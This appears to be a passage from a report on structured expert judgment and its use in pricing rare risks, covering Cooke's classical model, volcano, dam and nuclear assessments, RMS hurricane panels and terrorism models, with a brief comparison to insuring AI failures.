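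Cooke ran his own test on 13 older studies with at least 16 seed questions each. He set the weights on one half of the questions, tested them on the other half, and then swapped the halves. Performance weights won 20 of the 26 comparisons. He gave 0.0012 as the probability of such a result if the methods were equally good, but that is the probability of more than 20 wins. The probability of at least 20 is about 0.005, so the result still favours performance weights, though less strongly than he claimed.

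Other researchers got mixed results from the older studies. *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model* (Lin and Cheng, 2009) reports no significant difference between performance and equal weights across 40 studies when questions are removed one at a time, as Clemen had done. Lin and Cheng had found a significant difference across 28 studies the year before. Cooke replies that many of their figures do not match the published ones. For a panel on space debris, they give performance weights a combined score of 0.000006, while the published score is 0.25. In 2014, Justin Eggstaff and colleagues tried every possible split of the seed questions in 62 studies, and performance weights did better than equal weights in 45.

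Eggstaff's program also contained errors, which he and others found after publication. Colson and Cooke used a corrected version, which they describe as the only cross-validation program that matches the standard software. Most of the favourable evidence therefore comes from one program and from researchers who developed or regularly use the classical model. The data are public, so a sceptic could repeat the work independently.

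### Skill, luck and the random expert hypothesis

Critics also doubt that about ten questions can separate skill from luck. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, accepts that a test this short can detect only large differences. Statisticians usually want at least five expected observations in each interval, far more than ten seed questions provide. Cooke defends the test by arguing that differences within real panels are usually large and that more questions would tire the experts.

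Even so, the weights can depend heavily on which questions the analyst asks. A 2018 panel on melting ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions. When Cooke and colleagues set the weights using 13 questions at a time, eight experts received some weight in at least one of the 560 possible splits. For seven of them, the weight ranged from zero to one. The researchers conclude that cross-validation supports the method but not any specific set of weights. This matters to an insurer because it would be buying one set of weights from one panel.

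A more direct test of the role of luck used the random expert hypothesis. It holds that differences between experts' scores come from chance influences, such as a moment's distraction or the choice of questions, and not from lasting differences between the experts. If that were true, shuffling the answers among the experts should make no difference.

If a panel of 15 experts answers 10 seed questions, a computer can shuffle the answers to each question separately and give one to each of 15 imaginary experts. It then scores the imaginary experts. A real panel with a few very good members will usually have a higher average accuracy than its shuffled versions, because shuffling mixes the good members' answers with everyone else's.

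The researchers shuffled each of the 49 panels 1,000 times. By chance alone, two or three of the real panels should have had a higher average accuracy than 95% of their shuffled versions. Twenty did, and the probability of that happening by chance is less than 1 in a trillion. The researchers estimate that chance alone may still account for the results in about a fifth of the panels.

This is strong evidence that some experts answer consistently better than others within a single session, but weaker evidence of lasting skill. An expert who is ill that day may do badly on every question, and shuffling would break up her run of bad answers just as it would break up an incompetent expert's. It would also break up a run of good answers that came from one lucky assumption that helped an expert with several related seed questions.

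Rejecting the hypothesis does not show that performance weights are better than equal weights, although Cooke and colleagues argue that it does. Experts can differ in skill while a short test measures the differences too poorly to improve on a simple average. Similarly, economists have long known that simple averages of economic forecasts often beat weights that are optimal in theory, partly because forecasters have to estimate those weights from limited data. Clemen drew attention to this pattern in a 1989 survey, long before he examined Cooke's method. Only a direct comparison on new questions can show whether performance weights are good enough to use, so the cross-validation results are more relevant here despite their lower statistical power.

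### Whether seed questions measure expertise

Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe raised a more basic objection in 2015. They argued that unequal weights were unlikely to bring significant benefits because expertise is so hard to measure reliably and validly. Someone might know the recent statistics in her field very well and still have a poor understanding of what causes a disaster. In reply, *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) pointed out that their evaluation had not used the extensive public data on expert performance. Bolger and Rowe answered in *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015) that only experimental evidence could settle the matter.

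The public data show that performance on some seed questions predicts performance on others, so the scores measure some skill. But cross-validation also tests the weights on seed questions, so it cannot show that this skill carries over to the target questions. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that their results might not extend to the target questions if the differences between experts come from something specific to the seed questions. An experiment could help by giving participants target questions whose answers the researchers know but withhold. However, questions with known answers may differ from the ones clients most need to ask.

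Experts may also share mistakes. If five members of a panel rely on the same report, equal weights count that report five times. Performance weights offer limited protection, because Cooke's method scores each expert separately and does not check whether two good experts learned from the same source. Cooke and colleagues cite a 2017 analysis by Kevin Wilson, which found that very few experts in the older studies had strongly correlated errors. That is reassuring about the seed questions, but less so about an event nobody has seen, where a whole panel might share an assumption that no seed question tests.

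### Why averaging percentiles gives overconfident results

Averaging the experts' percentiles (also called quantiles) hides their disagreement, as it did with Anna and Ben. In a more extreme case, if one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, the combined range is 5 to 6, which is outside both. Cooke and colleagues report that such cases are not uncommon.

The reason is easy to see in the formula. If F⁻¹(r) and G⁻¹(r) are the values that two experts give for percentile r, the average is

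H⁻¹(r) = ½[F⁻¹(r) + G⁻¹(r)].

The width of the new 90% range is H⁻¹(0.95) − H⁻¹(0.05), which is the average width of the two experts' ranges, however far apart those ranges are. If the experts are overconfident, as most in the database were, the averaged distribution will usually be overconfident too. Colson and Cooke call the method harmonic weighting because, at each percentile, the combined probability density is the harmonic mean of the experts' densities.

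In the 33 studies, averages of percentiles had a statistical accuracy below 0.05 in 18 cases and below 0.001 in nine. Kenneth Lichtendahl and colleagues, however, suggested in 2013 that averaging percentiles might work better than averaging probabilities. It can suit a panel of well-calibrated experts, since averaging their probabilities gives a wider distribution than necessary. But an analyst cannot know that the experts are well calibrated without testing them.

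Averaging the experts' medians can give a poor result even if the client wants only a single best estimate. In a study for the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for *Salmonella* in 2016. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, because a few very high estimates pulled it up. The medians of the equal-weight and performance-weight distributions were both close to 200.

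Across 570 such estimates, Cooke and colleagues found that the average of the experts' medians typically missed the truth by 1.46 times as much as the median of the equal-weight distribution, and by 1.65 times as much as the median of the performance-weight distribution. This implies that equal weights missed by only about 1.13 times as much as performance weights. Most of the improvement came from combining whole distributions, which requires no seed questions. Even the smaller gain from weighting may be overstated, because the researchers measured it on the same questions that set the weights.

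### What the studies have tested

*Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) lists terrorism, political violence, biological weapons and radioactive waste disposal among the subjects of the 49 studies. But the scores come from seed questions about measurable quantities, such as the number of contaminated beef samples. These questions hardly ever test an expert's probability for a rare event, which a few years of records could neither confirm nor refute.

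The scores are also a poor measure of how well experts judge extreme values. The analyst records only which of the four intervals contains the true answer, so an answer just above the 95th percentile counts the same as one a thousand times higher. Cooke describes the tails of experts' distributions as "poorly constrained", and he chose an information score that is insensitive to them. An insurer's capital depends on these tails. Even if one perfectly calibrated expert had answered all 580 seed questions in the 49 studies, she would expect only about three of the true answers to exceed her 99.5th percentile, the level of a 1-in-200-year loss.

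## Expert judgment in volcano, dam and nuclear risk

Public authorities have used expert probabilities for rare disasters since the 1970s, without proof that experts can estimate such small probabilities accurately. Well-documented cases include a volcano on Montserrat, old earth dams in Britain and nuclear plants in the United States. In each case, the experts' estimates can be checked at least partly against later evidence.

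### The Soufrière Hills eruption on Montserrat

In 1976, a volcano on the Caribbean island of Guadeloupe showed signs of erupting, and the authorities evacuated a large population for several months. The feared eruption never happened. Aspinall (2006) recounts in *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment* that scientists argued in public during the crisis and volcanology lost credibility. Willy Aspinall and his colleague Gordon Woo later suggested that volcanologists use Cooke's classical model in an emergency, so that officials would receive one documented assessment instead of conflicting opinions.

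Their opportunity came in July 1995, when the Soufrière Hills volcano on the British territory of Montserrat erupted after about 400 quiet years. About 12,000 people lived on the island. The main danger was pyroclastic flows, fast avalanches of hot rock, ash and gas that kill almost everyone in their path. They devastated the capital, Plymouth. *Risk assessment at the Soufrière Hills volcano, Montserrat* (Aspinall, Sparks and Wadge, 2009) puts the economic losses at over $1 billion by 2001.

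The first elicitations took place within weeks. The organisers hurriedly wrote a few seed questions, such as what percentage of deaths pyroclastic flows had caused worldwide and what one well-known evacuation had cost. They wanted to test how well people reasoned about volcanic hazards rather than how much geology they knew. These questions resembled their targets less closely than the Great Lakes fish-catch questions had, and Aspinall concedes that scores are harder to justify in volcanology than in a more precisely defined field such as meteorology.

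More than 70 scientists and support staff worked at the Montserrat Volcano Observatory over the next decade, and nearly all of them took the test. Under the standard scoring, the highest weight was 48,000 times the lowest. Aspinall could narrow this gap by multiplying each expert's test statistic by a fraction, as if there had been fewer seed questions. Halving the statistic reduced the ratio to 174, and dividing it by three reduced it to 27. Calleo's correction for related questions uses the same arithmetic, but Aspinall used it partly because he found that the people commissioning a study accepted smaller differences more easily. The adjustment also widened the combined distribution, because experts with extreme views kept more influence.

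In March 1997, the Montserrat Volcano Observatory asked 15 scientists how much longer the Soufriere Hills eruption would last, among other questions. Its *Overview of the Eruption at Soufriere Hills Volcano, Montserrat* (1997) gives a mean of 2.4 years, with an upper end of about 50 years because some similar eruptions had continued for decades. The observatory warned readers not to take the mean literally. The eruptive period ended in 2010, so the mean was about ten years too short, although the range included the right answer.

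The same document reviews earlier forecasts. The scientists had put the probability of a significant explosive eruption at 10%, and one occurred on 17 September 1996. One eruption does not show that 10% was too low, since events with that probability should happen one time in ten. It is more worrying that the scientists did not recognise the build-up while it was happening.

### From elicited probabilities to evacuation zones

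On 25 June 1997, pyroclastic flows on Montserrat killed at least 19 people who had entered the exclusion zone against official advice. Scientists met in Antigua that December to judge what the volcano might do over the next six months. *Preliminary Assessment of Volcanic Risk on Montserrat* (Baxter, Woo and Pomonis, 1998) helped the observatory turn those judgments into probabilities of death.

For each possible event, such as the collapse of part of the lava dome, the analysts started with a most likely probability and a plausible range. They did the same for the conditions that would bring the event to an inhabited area, such as the direction of the wind or the collapse. They also estimated what share of the people in each of five zones the event would hit. A computer then drew one value from each distribution, multiplied the values along the chain and repeated this 10,000 times. The result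 was an exceedance curve like the ones insurers use, but for deaths instead of money.

| Where people live | At least 1 death in six months | At least 10 deaths | At least 50 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in November 1997 | 9–13% | 1.0–1.5% | 0.3–1.0% |
| Nobody in the exclusion zone | 0.35–0.5% | 0.26–0.35% | 0.2% |
| Everyone north of Lawyer's Mountain | 0.18–0.22% | 0.10% | 0.03% |
| Everyone in the zone farthest from the volcano | 0.12–0.15% | 0.04% | 0.02% |

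Only 134 of the 4,089 people left on the island lived in the exclusion zone. Moving them out would have cut the chance of any death about 25-fold, but the chance of 50 or more deaths at most fivefold, because an eruption large enough to kill 50 people would also reach homes farther north.

This comparison does not require very accurate probabilities. If the scientists had overestimated the probability of every eruption tenfold, correcting the error would lower all the figures in the table by roughly the same factor, and moving those 134 people would still remove most of the risk of a death. A company selling life insurance on the island would have needed the figures themselves to be accurate.

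After an earlier elicitation, the scientists had called the town of Salem unsafe and recommended a full evacuation, but officials could not tell from the probabilities for the north whether it was safe. The January 1998 assessment therefore used the descriptive scale of England's Chief Medical Officer. A resident of the zone around Salem faced about a 1 in 450 chance of death per year, which is "moderate" on that scale. In the north, the chance was below 1 in 100,000, or "minimal".

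A Scientific Advisory Committee took over the assessments in 2003 and met about every six months, usually to estimate the probabilities of 10 to 30 scenarios over the coming year. Peter Baxter and his colleagues had warned that a major change in the volcano would make their figures obsolete, and the committee likewise treated each assessment as valid only until the next significant event.

### How the Montserrat forecasts scored

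Aspinall and the volcanologist Geoff Wadge reviewed the assessments made between 1997 and 2011, and later summarised what they had learned. Aspinall and Wadge (2015), in *Risk assessment case history*, compared 110 scenario probabilities with what happened. They used the Brier score, which for a single forecast is

B = (p − o)²,

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. The skill score, 1 − B/B₀, compares this with the score B₀ of a baseline forecast, and is positive when the experts do better. Of the 110 forecasts, 75 concerned threats to life, and 83% of those had positive skill.

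This is good evidence that the experts knew something, but it does not show that their small probabilities were accurate. Aspinall and Wadge call the baseline "uninformed". If that means a 50% chance, then when an event does not happen, a forecast of 10% has a skill score of 0.96 and a forecast of 1% has a score of 0.9996. Both easily beat the baseline, yet an insurer would charge about ten times as much for the first risk as for the second. The forecasts also came from one group watching one volcano, so they are not 75 independent tests.

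Aspinall and Wadge add that no hazard had surprised the scientists or exceeded the size and intensity of their scenarios, and that the volcano had killed nobody since June 1997. The committee's probabilities cannot fully explain this record, because the observatory also gave day-to-day advice. The authorities never formally explained their decisions to the committee. Few if any changes to the zone boundaries followed directly from a specific piece of the committee's advice, although most were consistent with the risks it had estimated. Some pyroclastic flows travelled far enough that they could easily have injured or killed people if officials had not restricted access.

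The British government still funds the committee, which, according to COMET's *Montserrat Volcano Observatory*, now assesses the volcano once a year. In June 2026, the observatory's director gave a 15.6% chance of significant activity within a year, according to Discover Montserrat's *Volcano Still Active, But Creating New Opportunities for Montserrat, Says MVO Director* (2026). The decimal point suggests more precision than anyone could check, because a quiet year would be only slightly more likely if the true probability were 5% than if it were 15.6%. By November, the observatory was reporting that unrest had continued to decline, according to Discover Montserrat's *Soufrière Hills Volcano Continues to Show Declining Levels of Unrest, MVO Reports* (2026).

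### Internal erosion in British dams

Water seeping through an earth dam can carry soil away and open a channel that grows until the dam fails. This process, called internal erosion, accounts for 46% of historical embankment dam failures, according to a figure cited by Robbins and Griffiths (2018). It is often invisible from outside, and the British government wanted to know how to detect it early, particularly in old dams built without filters or instruments. The speed of the erosion determines how often these dams should be inspected.

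*Use of expert opinion elicitation to quantify the internal erosion process* (Brown and Aspinall, 2004) describes an 11-person panel of seven consultants, two representatives of dam owners and two academics. The panel answered 11 seed questions and 63 target questions. The organisers struggled to find relevant seed questions that most of the panel could not already answer. The experts had to finish in the room because they could have found the answers in published papers.

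The target questions followed the process of failure, covering how many dams leak, the smallest leak an inspector would notice, the flow at which engineers lose control of the reservoir, and the time from detection to failure. In a first workshop, answers to some questions split into high and low groups. Most of these splits disappeared after the organisers held a second workshop with more discussion and added the two academics. On one question about time to failure, however, no value fell within more than four of the 11 experts' ranges.

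The people who commissioned the study also influenced the weights. Aspinall explains that they first asked for every expert to keep some weight and for the highest weight to be no more than 100 times the lowest. A later analysis dropped low scorers but kept at least six of the 11 experts. On one target question, the combined 90% range was 17.5 to 22,000 with all the experts and 50.8 to 25,000 with the top six. Removing the other five raised the median from 987 to 1,470 and reduced the ratio between the ends of the range from about 1,260 to about 490, but the top six were still very uncertain.

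The panel's best estimate for dams with a core of compacted wet clay, known as puddle clay, was that the fastest 2% would fail within a day of the first worrying signs and the slowest 2% would take more than about four months. Brown and Aspinall could compare this with a questionnaire sent to 117 dam owners, engineers and research bodies, which had produced 34 reports of serious incidents. The respondents thought 75% of the dams would have taken longer than four months to fail if nobody had intervened.

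The questionnaire does not settle this large disagreement. Its respondents were also guessing how quickly the dams would have failed, because someone had intervened and the dams had survived. Their incidents may also have been slower than average, since a slow leak gives people more time to save the dam. Later evidence gives some support to the slower estimates. Brown and Gosden found that recorded incidents at dams more than five years old generally developed much more slowly than those in the first years after construction. They also found that erosion in British dams was much faster along the contact with a structure than within the body of the dam. An average for all dams would hide that difference, which matters to an owner choosing between daily and monthly inspections.

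British guidance also offered a way to estimate failure probabilities without a panel. *Developments in management of reservoir safety in UK* describes a method that scores a dam's condition from 0 to 10 and converts the score to an annual probability of failure. The probability for dams in the worst condition comes from 25 years of performance data. Failures of dams in the best condition are too rare to count, so the method relies on judgment and assumes a probability of 1 in 10 million.

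### Dam safety in the United States

Quantitative risk assessment is routine in dam safety reviews in the United States and Australia, according to *Comparison of methods used to determine the probability of failure* (Eddleston and Carter, 2006). The main American agencies, the Bureau of Reclamation and the Army Corps of Engineers, own hundreds of dams and cannot repair them all at once, so their engineers use estimated probabilities to decide which dams need attention first.

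A team draws an event tree for each way a dam might fail and estimates the probability of every step. Suppose that for one dam the annual chance that water reaches a flaw is 0.2. The chance is then 0.1 that erosion starts, 0.2 that no filter stops it, 0.25 that the channel keeps growing, and 0.1 that nobody intervenes in time. Multiplying these gives an annual failure probability of 1 in 10,000. Under its guidelines, the Bureau sees a case for reducing the risk when the probability is above that level.

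Each step is easier to think about than the whole failure, but the errors multiply. Suppose the 90% range for each of the five steps extends a factor of three in either direction. If the errors are independent, some will cancel, and the range for the final estimate will extend a factor of about 12 in either direction (3 raised to the power √5). If one overconfident engineer is too optimistic by a factor of three at every step, the final estimate will be too low by a factor of 243.

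American teams usually settle on their estimates through discussion and do not score their members on seed questions. Manuals used by the two agencies help engineers translate words into numbers, such as 0.9 for "likely", 0.1 for "unlikely" and 0.01 for "very unlikely". This makes the estimates more consistent, but a debate over the word "very" can change the final probability tenfold. Bridle (2021), in *Applying Internal Erosion Mechanics to improve Internal Erosion Risk Assessments*, proposes using erosion mechanics to improve these assessments. For some steps, engineers can calculate whether water will move the soil instead of voting on it.

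### The Reactor Safety Study and its successors

The nuclear industry faced the same problem earlier. By the early 1970s, American utilities were building dozens of large reactors, but none had suffered a meltdown, so analysts could not estimate a meltdown rate from their record. The Reactor Safety Study, directed by the engineer Norman Rasmussen and published in 1975, used event trees to trace how accidents might develop at two plants. It took the failure rates of pumps, valves and pipes from operating records when it could, and filled the gaps with data from other industries and expert opinion.

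The study documented these judgments, so reviewers could see how uncertain they were. For the rupture of one section of large pipe, it used a median probability of 1 in 10 billion per hour, with a 90% range a factor of 30 in either direction, making the top about 900 times the bottom. Combining thousands of such figures, the study estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation, with an upper bound of about once in 3,000 years.

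A review committee led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, but it could not say whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary in January 1979. Two months later, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators misread what was happening, and about half of the core melted. The study had identified small leaks and human error as important causes of meltdowns, so its description of how an accident might happen proved more reliable than its stated margins of error.

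The NRC tried again with a study of five plants, published in 1990 and usually known as NUREG-1150. It used panels of specialists for questions that neither records nor computer models could settle, such as whether a containment building would withstand the pressure of a particular accident. The experts were trained in probability, heard one another's evidence, broke the questions into parts and then gave their judgments individually. Analysts averaged these judgments with equal weights and did not use seed questions. The mean estimated frequency of core damage from failures inside the plant was about 4 in 100,000 per year at Surry in Virginia, but about 4 in a million per year at Grand Gulf in Mississippi. The NRC used this kind of analysis to look for weak points in plants, and in 1988 it had already asked operators to do the same for their own reactors.

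During the 1990s, the NRC and the European Commission jointly studied what would happen after a reactor released radioactive material. According to Aspinall, they combined the NUREG-1150 approach with many elements of the classical model. The experts estimated quantities that someone could in principle measure, such as the concentration of a released substance at a given distance downwind, rather than the abstract parameters of the computer models. The analysts then worked backwards to find parameter values that would reproduce the experts' estimates.

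This choice also made it easier to find seed questions. In tracer experiments, researchers release a harmless substance and measure where it goes, so analysts could ask the experts to predict measurements they had not seen. These questions tested the experts' knowledge of the physical process that would also carry radioactive material, but not their estimates of how often a reactor would release it.

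### Core-damage estimates and the operating record

Commercial reactors have operated for about 20,000 reactor-years worldwide. The Reactor Safety Study estimated one core meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years, which implies about one meltdown over that period. Five large power reactors have melted down: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and three units at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. The observed rate is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, five times the study's central estimate but below its upper bound.

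The comparison is somewhat unfair to the study, which examined two American plants, because Chernobyl had a very different design. The Fukushima meltdowns all followed one earthquake and tsunami, which disabled the power supplies of several reactors at once. Counting them as one accident reduces the observed rate to about 1 in 7,000. For an insurer, however, three meltdowns from one event are an example of accumulation risk.

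American reactors have had one meltdown in about 5,000 reactor-years. At the study's central estimate, the chance of at least one by now would be about 22%. If the true rate were five times as high, the chance would be about 71%. Half a century of operation has therefore not shown which rate is closer to the truth, although a premium based on the higher rate would be five times as large.

### What these experts had to work with

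The experts in these cases understood much of the physical process, even when they disagreed about the numbers. For example, a pyroclastic flow starts at the volcano and tends to follow valleys, and water has to flow through a dam before it can carry the soil away. This knowledge narrows the range of plausible scenarios and lets analysts break a disaster into steps, some of which they can calculate or test experimentally. It also helps them identify related measurements to use as seed questions, although the Montserrat and dam studies show that good seed questions can be hard to find.

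The estimates also went to public bodies that could act on relative risks, as the authorities on Montserrat could when they set the exclusion zone. A dam agency can repair its riskiest dams first even if every probability is too high by the same factor. An insurer can use relative risks to choose customers or charge some more than others, but the overall level of its premiums depends on the absolute probabilities.

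AI shares some of these features. Analysts can split an AI loss into steps, such as the failure of a model, its spread to customers and the resulting claims. They could draw seed questions for some steps from records of outages, software faults and routine errors. But researchers understand much less about why a model fails than engineers do about why a dam leaks, and they cannot reliably predict which unfamiliar situations would cause thousands of copies to fail together. Developers also replace their models every few months, so even a good record may describe a system that few customers still use. Governments could use comparative estimates to decide which AI systems to inspect or restrict, but a private insurer could not use them to set a price.

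## Insurance already priced on expert judgment

Insurers have charged premiums that rested on the opinions of a few experts. The best-documented case began after the 2005 hurricane season, when RMS, a California firm whose catastrophe models insurers use to estimate losses, asked four scientists how many storms to expect. RMS (2007) defended the practice to American insurance regulators by citing the record of expert elicitation in earthquake, volcano and nuclear risk. But the published account of the hurricane panel mentions no seed questions, which test experts against known answers, whereas nearly all the scientists who assessed the volcano on Montserrat had answered them.

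### Four scientists and a hurricane rate

A catastrophe model simulates thousands of possible storms, estimates the wind at each insured building, converts the wind into damage and applies the terms of each policy. The assumed number of storms per year affects every later step, and modellers had traditionally set it to the historical average. From 1900 to 2005, about 1.7 hurricanes a year struck the United States, of which about 0.7 were major, with winds of at least 111 miles an hour.

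RMS doubted that this average still applied. *Atlantic basin, U.S. and Caribbean landfall activity rates over the 2006–2010 period* (Lonfat, Boissonnade and Muir-Wood, 2007) gives the firm's own account. The Atlantic had been unusually active since 1995, and most researchers expected that to continue for at least ten years. RMS also distrusted purely statistical forecasts. One such forecast, issued in 2000, had put the chance of 15 or more American landfalls in five years below 3%.

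In October 2005, RMS brought together the established hurricane researchers Jim Elsner, Kerry Emanuel, Tom Knutson and Mark Saunders. They met for four hours in a Bermuda hotel, according to *Florida insurers rely on dubious storm model*, St. John's (2010) investigation for the Sarasota Herald-Tribune. RMS supplied the storm records, a mediator and an analyst who ran calculations on request. It asked how many hurricanes would form over the next five years, how many would reach the United States, how many would hit the Caribbean, and how long the active period would last. It did not explain how it would use the answers to estimate insured losses.

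For the Atlantic as a whole, the scientists settled on a mixture that gave 90% of the weight to the years since 1995 and 10% to the average since 1950. For American landfalls, each scientist stated the probability that the coming rate would exceed certain benchmarks, such as the average since 1900. RMS converted these probabilities into rates and averaged them, which gave 2.1 landfalling hurricanes a year, 0.9 of them major. The estimated rate of major landfalls was 35% higher than in the long-term record.

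RMS tried several pooling rules, including one that gave more weight to scientists whose own estimates varied less. In Cooke's classical model, an expert gains little from being precise unless she is also accurate, but RMS had no accuracy scores. The choice of rule changed the results by only a few percent. The scientists' estimates of the major hurricane rate were within about 5% of one another.

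Such close agreement is reassuring only if the panel represented the field. St. John reports that all four scientists belonged to a camp that believed hurricane activity was rising. As a check, Lonfat and colleagues calculated the landfall rate during historically active periods and got almost the same answer as the panel. But the panel had studied the same records, and the calculation assumed the active period would continue, which was the point in dispute.

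### How the new rate reached Florida homeowners

In March 2006, RMS announced that its new rate would raise average annual losses in its model by 40% across Florida, the Gulf Coast and the Southeast, and by 25% to 30% farther north (Insurance Journal, *Risk Management Solutions Predicts Hurricane Activity to Increase Losses by 40 Percent*, 2006). Losses with a 1% to 2% chance of being exceeded in a given year rose less, by roughly 15% to 25% according to Lonfat and colleagues. The new rate therefore raised the pure premium proportionally more than the extreme losses for which insurers hold capital.

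In December 2005, the rating agency A.M. Best said it would test whether insurers could survive two 1-in-100-year hurricanes in a row, as calculated with the new five-year rate. St. John estimates that the industry needed another $82 billion to pass. By January 2006, four months before RMS released the finished model, at least six reinsurers, which sell insurance to insurers, were already using the new rate in their prices.

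Florida law requires a state commission to approve a catastrophe model before insurers can use it to set homeowners' rates, and the commission never approved the five-year version. But the law did not stop reinsurers from using it, and insurers passed the cost of reinsurance on to homeowners. State Farm raised its estimate of potential hurricane losses by $1.5 billion, bought more reinsurance from its parent company, and raised its Florida rates by 47%. Allstate increased the losses in its long-term model by 41% to reflect a "climate cycle" and asked for a 22% rate increase.

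The four scientists were only partly responsible for this. Hurricane Katrina had just cost insurers about $40 billion, and St. John accepts that Floridians would have paid more in any case. The panel contributed a specific number that a rating agency could put into its test and an insurer could cite when asking for more money.

### What the regulator and the scientists objected to

RMS submitted the five-year model to the Florida commission but withdrew it in May 2007, after the commission's technical reviewers found that it did not meet several standards. Insurance Journal's *RMS Withdraws Five-Year Hurricane Model from Florida* (2007) cites commission member Howard Eagelfeld as saying that the reviewers questioned how RMS had chosen the scientists and what it had asked them, and could not verify that its elicitation method was acceptable. In a draft of their report, which St. John obtained,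 the reviewers also asked why there were so few scientists. Florida approved the model later that year, after RMS went back to the average since 1900, according to Colodny Fass' *RMS Revised Storm Model Gets Florida Okay*.

Two of the four scientists later withdrew their support for the estimates. Elsner told St. John, "We were just winging it." He had wanted to discuss where the storms would strike, because his research suggested activity would move north towards the Carolinas, but the facilitator said there was no time. Lonfat and colleagues confirm that the meeting left regional questions unanswered. RMS's researchers decided how to distribute the extra storms, and much of the increase fell on Florida. Emanuel came to doubt that anyone could predict major hurricanes five years ahead. Knutson said he would give the same answer again.

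Critics also saw a conflict of interest. In *United States hurricane landfalls and damages* (2009), the political scientist Roger Pielke observes that a higher rate brought financial benefits to many RMS clients. Insurers want premiums that are adequate and that regulators will accept, and a scientific panel can make a high estimate easier to defend. This does not show that RMS biased the result, but it is a good reason to have someone with no stake in the answer choose the experts.

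RMS replied that the historical average understated the danger, and that Florida was suppressing a credible view of risk to keep insurance affordable. It had a point, because using the average since 1900 also requires a judgment that the next five years will resemble the past century. That would be a poor assumption if warmer seas had permanently increased the number of storms. Still, anyone could recalculate the average the commission preferred, while outsiders could not examine how four scientists in a hotel room had arrived at 0.9.

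### A panel that random numbers could match

RMS held further elicitations. Seven experts met for a full day in October 2006 and produced almost the same rates after RMS had shown them several of its own statistical models. Claims Journal's *RMS Estimates High Level of Hurricane Activity for 2008-2012* (2007) reports that RMS kept the high rate in December 2007, although Claire Souch, its senior director of model management, acknowledged that experts still disagreed about the cause of the extra storms.

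The October 2008 panel had a much more experienced facilitator, Tony O'Hagan, a statistician who helped develop the Sheffield method. RMS had each of the seven experts distribute 30 tiddlywinks among 39 climate models according to how much they trusted each one, rather than estimate a hurricane rate, and then averaged the results. Pielke, who was on the panel, recounts in *82 billion prediction* (Pielke, 2010) that he later ranked the models with a random number generator and got practically the same outcome.

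If seven people spread their counters widely over 39 forecasts, the weighted average will usually be close to the simple average. The person who draws up the list of forecasts therefore has more influence than the experts who vote on it. A client who draws it up can largely determine the answer before the meeting, even if the facilitator runs the meeting well. Pielke thought the list was "biased upwards", and another panellist, Judith Curry, had no confidence in any of the models.

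The 2008 panel lowered the major hurricane rate from 0.9 to 0.8, a fall of 11%. St. John writes that the risk had fallen by a third, which is true only of the increase above the historical average. Insurers showed little interest in passing on the reduction. A broker at Towers Watson told her that many insurers had quickly adopted the five-year rate when it raised their estimates, but set aside the revision that would have lowered them.

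### How the forecast compared with later storms

The RMS rate implied that 10.5 hurricanes would strike the United States from 2006 to 2010. Only four did, none of them major and none in Florida. Karen Clark, who founded the competing firm AIR Worldwide, calculated that the near-term models had overestimated insured losses by as much as $53 billion over those years. In an earlier review, Clark (2009) had found all three leading firms' forecasts too high halfway through the period, although she inferred the landfall counts they predicted from their forecast increases in losses because the firms had not publicised the counts.

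The firms objected that five years prove little. In PropertyCasualty360 (2011), RMS describes its rate as an estimate of the average over many five-year periods. An executive at EQECAT, another modelling firm, noted that the result depends on when the count begins. Insured hurricane losses averaged about $3 billion a year from 2006 to 2010, but about $15 billion if 2004 and 2005 are included.

RMS assumed that landfalls follow a Poisson distribution, with each storm arriving independently of the others. On that assumption, the chance of four or fewer landfalls in five years is about 2% at 2.1 hurricanes a year and about 7% at the historical rate of 1.7. Exactly four landfalls are about three times as likely under the historical rate, which counts against the panel but not decisively. A conventional statistical test would need about 70 years of landfalls to tell the two rates apart reliably.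 Pielke reaches a similar conclusion and adds that with so many competing forecasts, one is bound to look skilful by luck.

RMS had stopped using expert panels by late 2010. Slides published by the Casualty Actuarial Society (2013) show that it combined nine statistical models into one forecast. Five-year forecasting remained difficult without the experts. In February 2017, RMS (2017) announced that its forecast for 2017 to 2021 had dropped slightly below the long-term average for the first time. Hurricanes Harvey and Irma struck that summer, and at least five major hurricanes hit the mainland over the forecast period, compared with a historical average of a little over three. Five or more would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

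According to Artemis, a news service covering catastrophe bonds, RMS eventually returned to long-term rates for these bonds because investors found those rates more useful. RMS still sells both versions, as Moody's *North Atlantic Hurricane Version 21* explains, so an insurer can see how much of its estimated loss depends on which one it uses.

### How insurers priced terrorism after 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers had almost no relevant claims data on large terrorist attacks in the United States, whereas hurricane modellers had a century of landfalls to work from. Many insurers tried to exclude such attacks from their policies. AIR, EQECAT and RMS all released terrorism models in 2002. Engineers could calculate the damage a truck bomb would do to an office tower, but the firms needed experts to estimate how often such attacks would happen.

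AIR used a version of Delphi with a team of former intelligence, military and law enforcement officials, who judged the likely number of attacks, the targets and the weapons. The chief architect of the RMS model was Gordon Woo, who had earlier worked on Montserrat. He used game theory to estimate how attackers would choose between targets, reasoning that guards at one building make a less protected one more attractive. Game theory could only divide the attacks among targets, so terrorism specialists still had to estimate how many there would be.

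The pure premium is proportional to the overall frequency of attacks. Suppose one attack in 1,000 would strike a particular tower and cause $200 million of damage. If experts expect one major attack every two years, the pure premium is 0.5 × 0.001 × $200 million = $100,000. If they expect one every 20 years, it is $10,000. Better engineering cannot narrow that gap, and there are few attacks to check the experts' estimates against.

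These judgments reached the market quickly. The Insurance Services Office used AIR's model to calculate advisory pure premiums for terrorism risk to commercial property. After discussions with regulators, it filed much lower ones for the cities at greatest risk. RMS offered clients reduced and increased threat outlooks alongside its standard one so they could see how their losses changed with the assumed threat.

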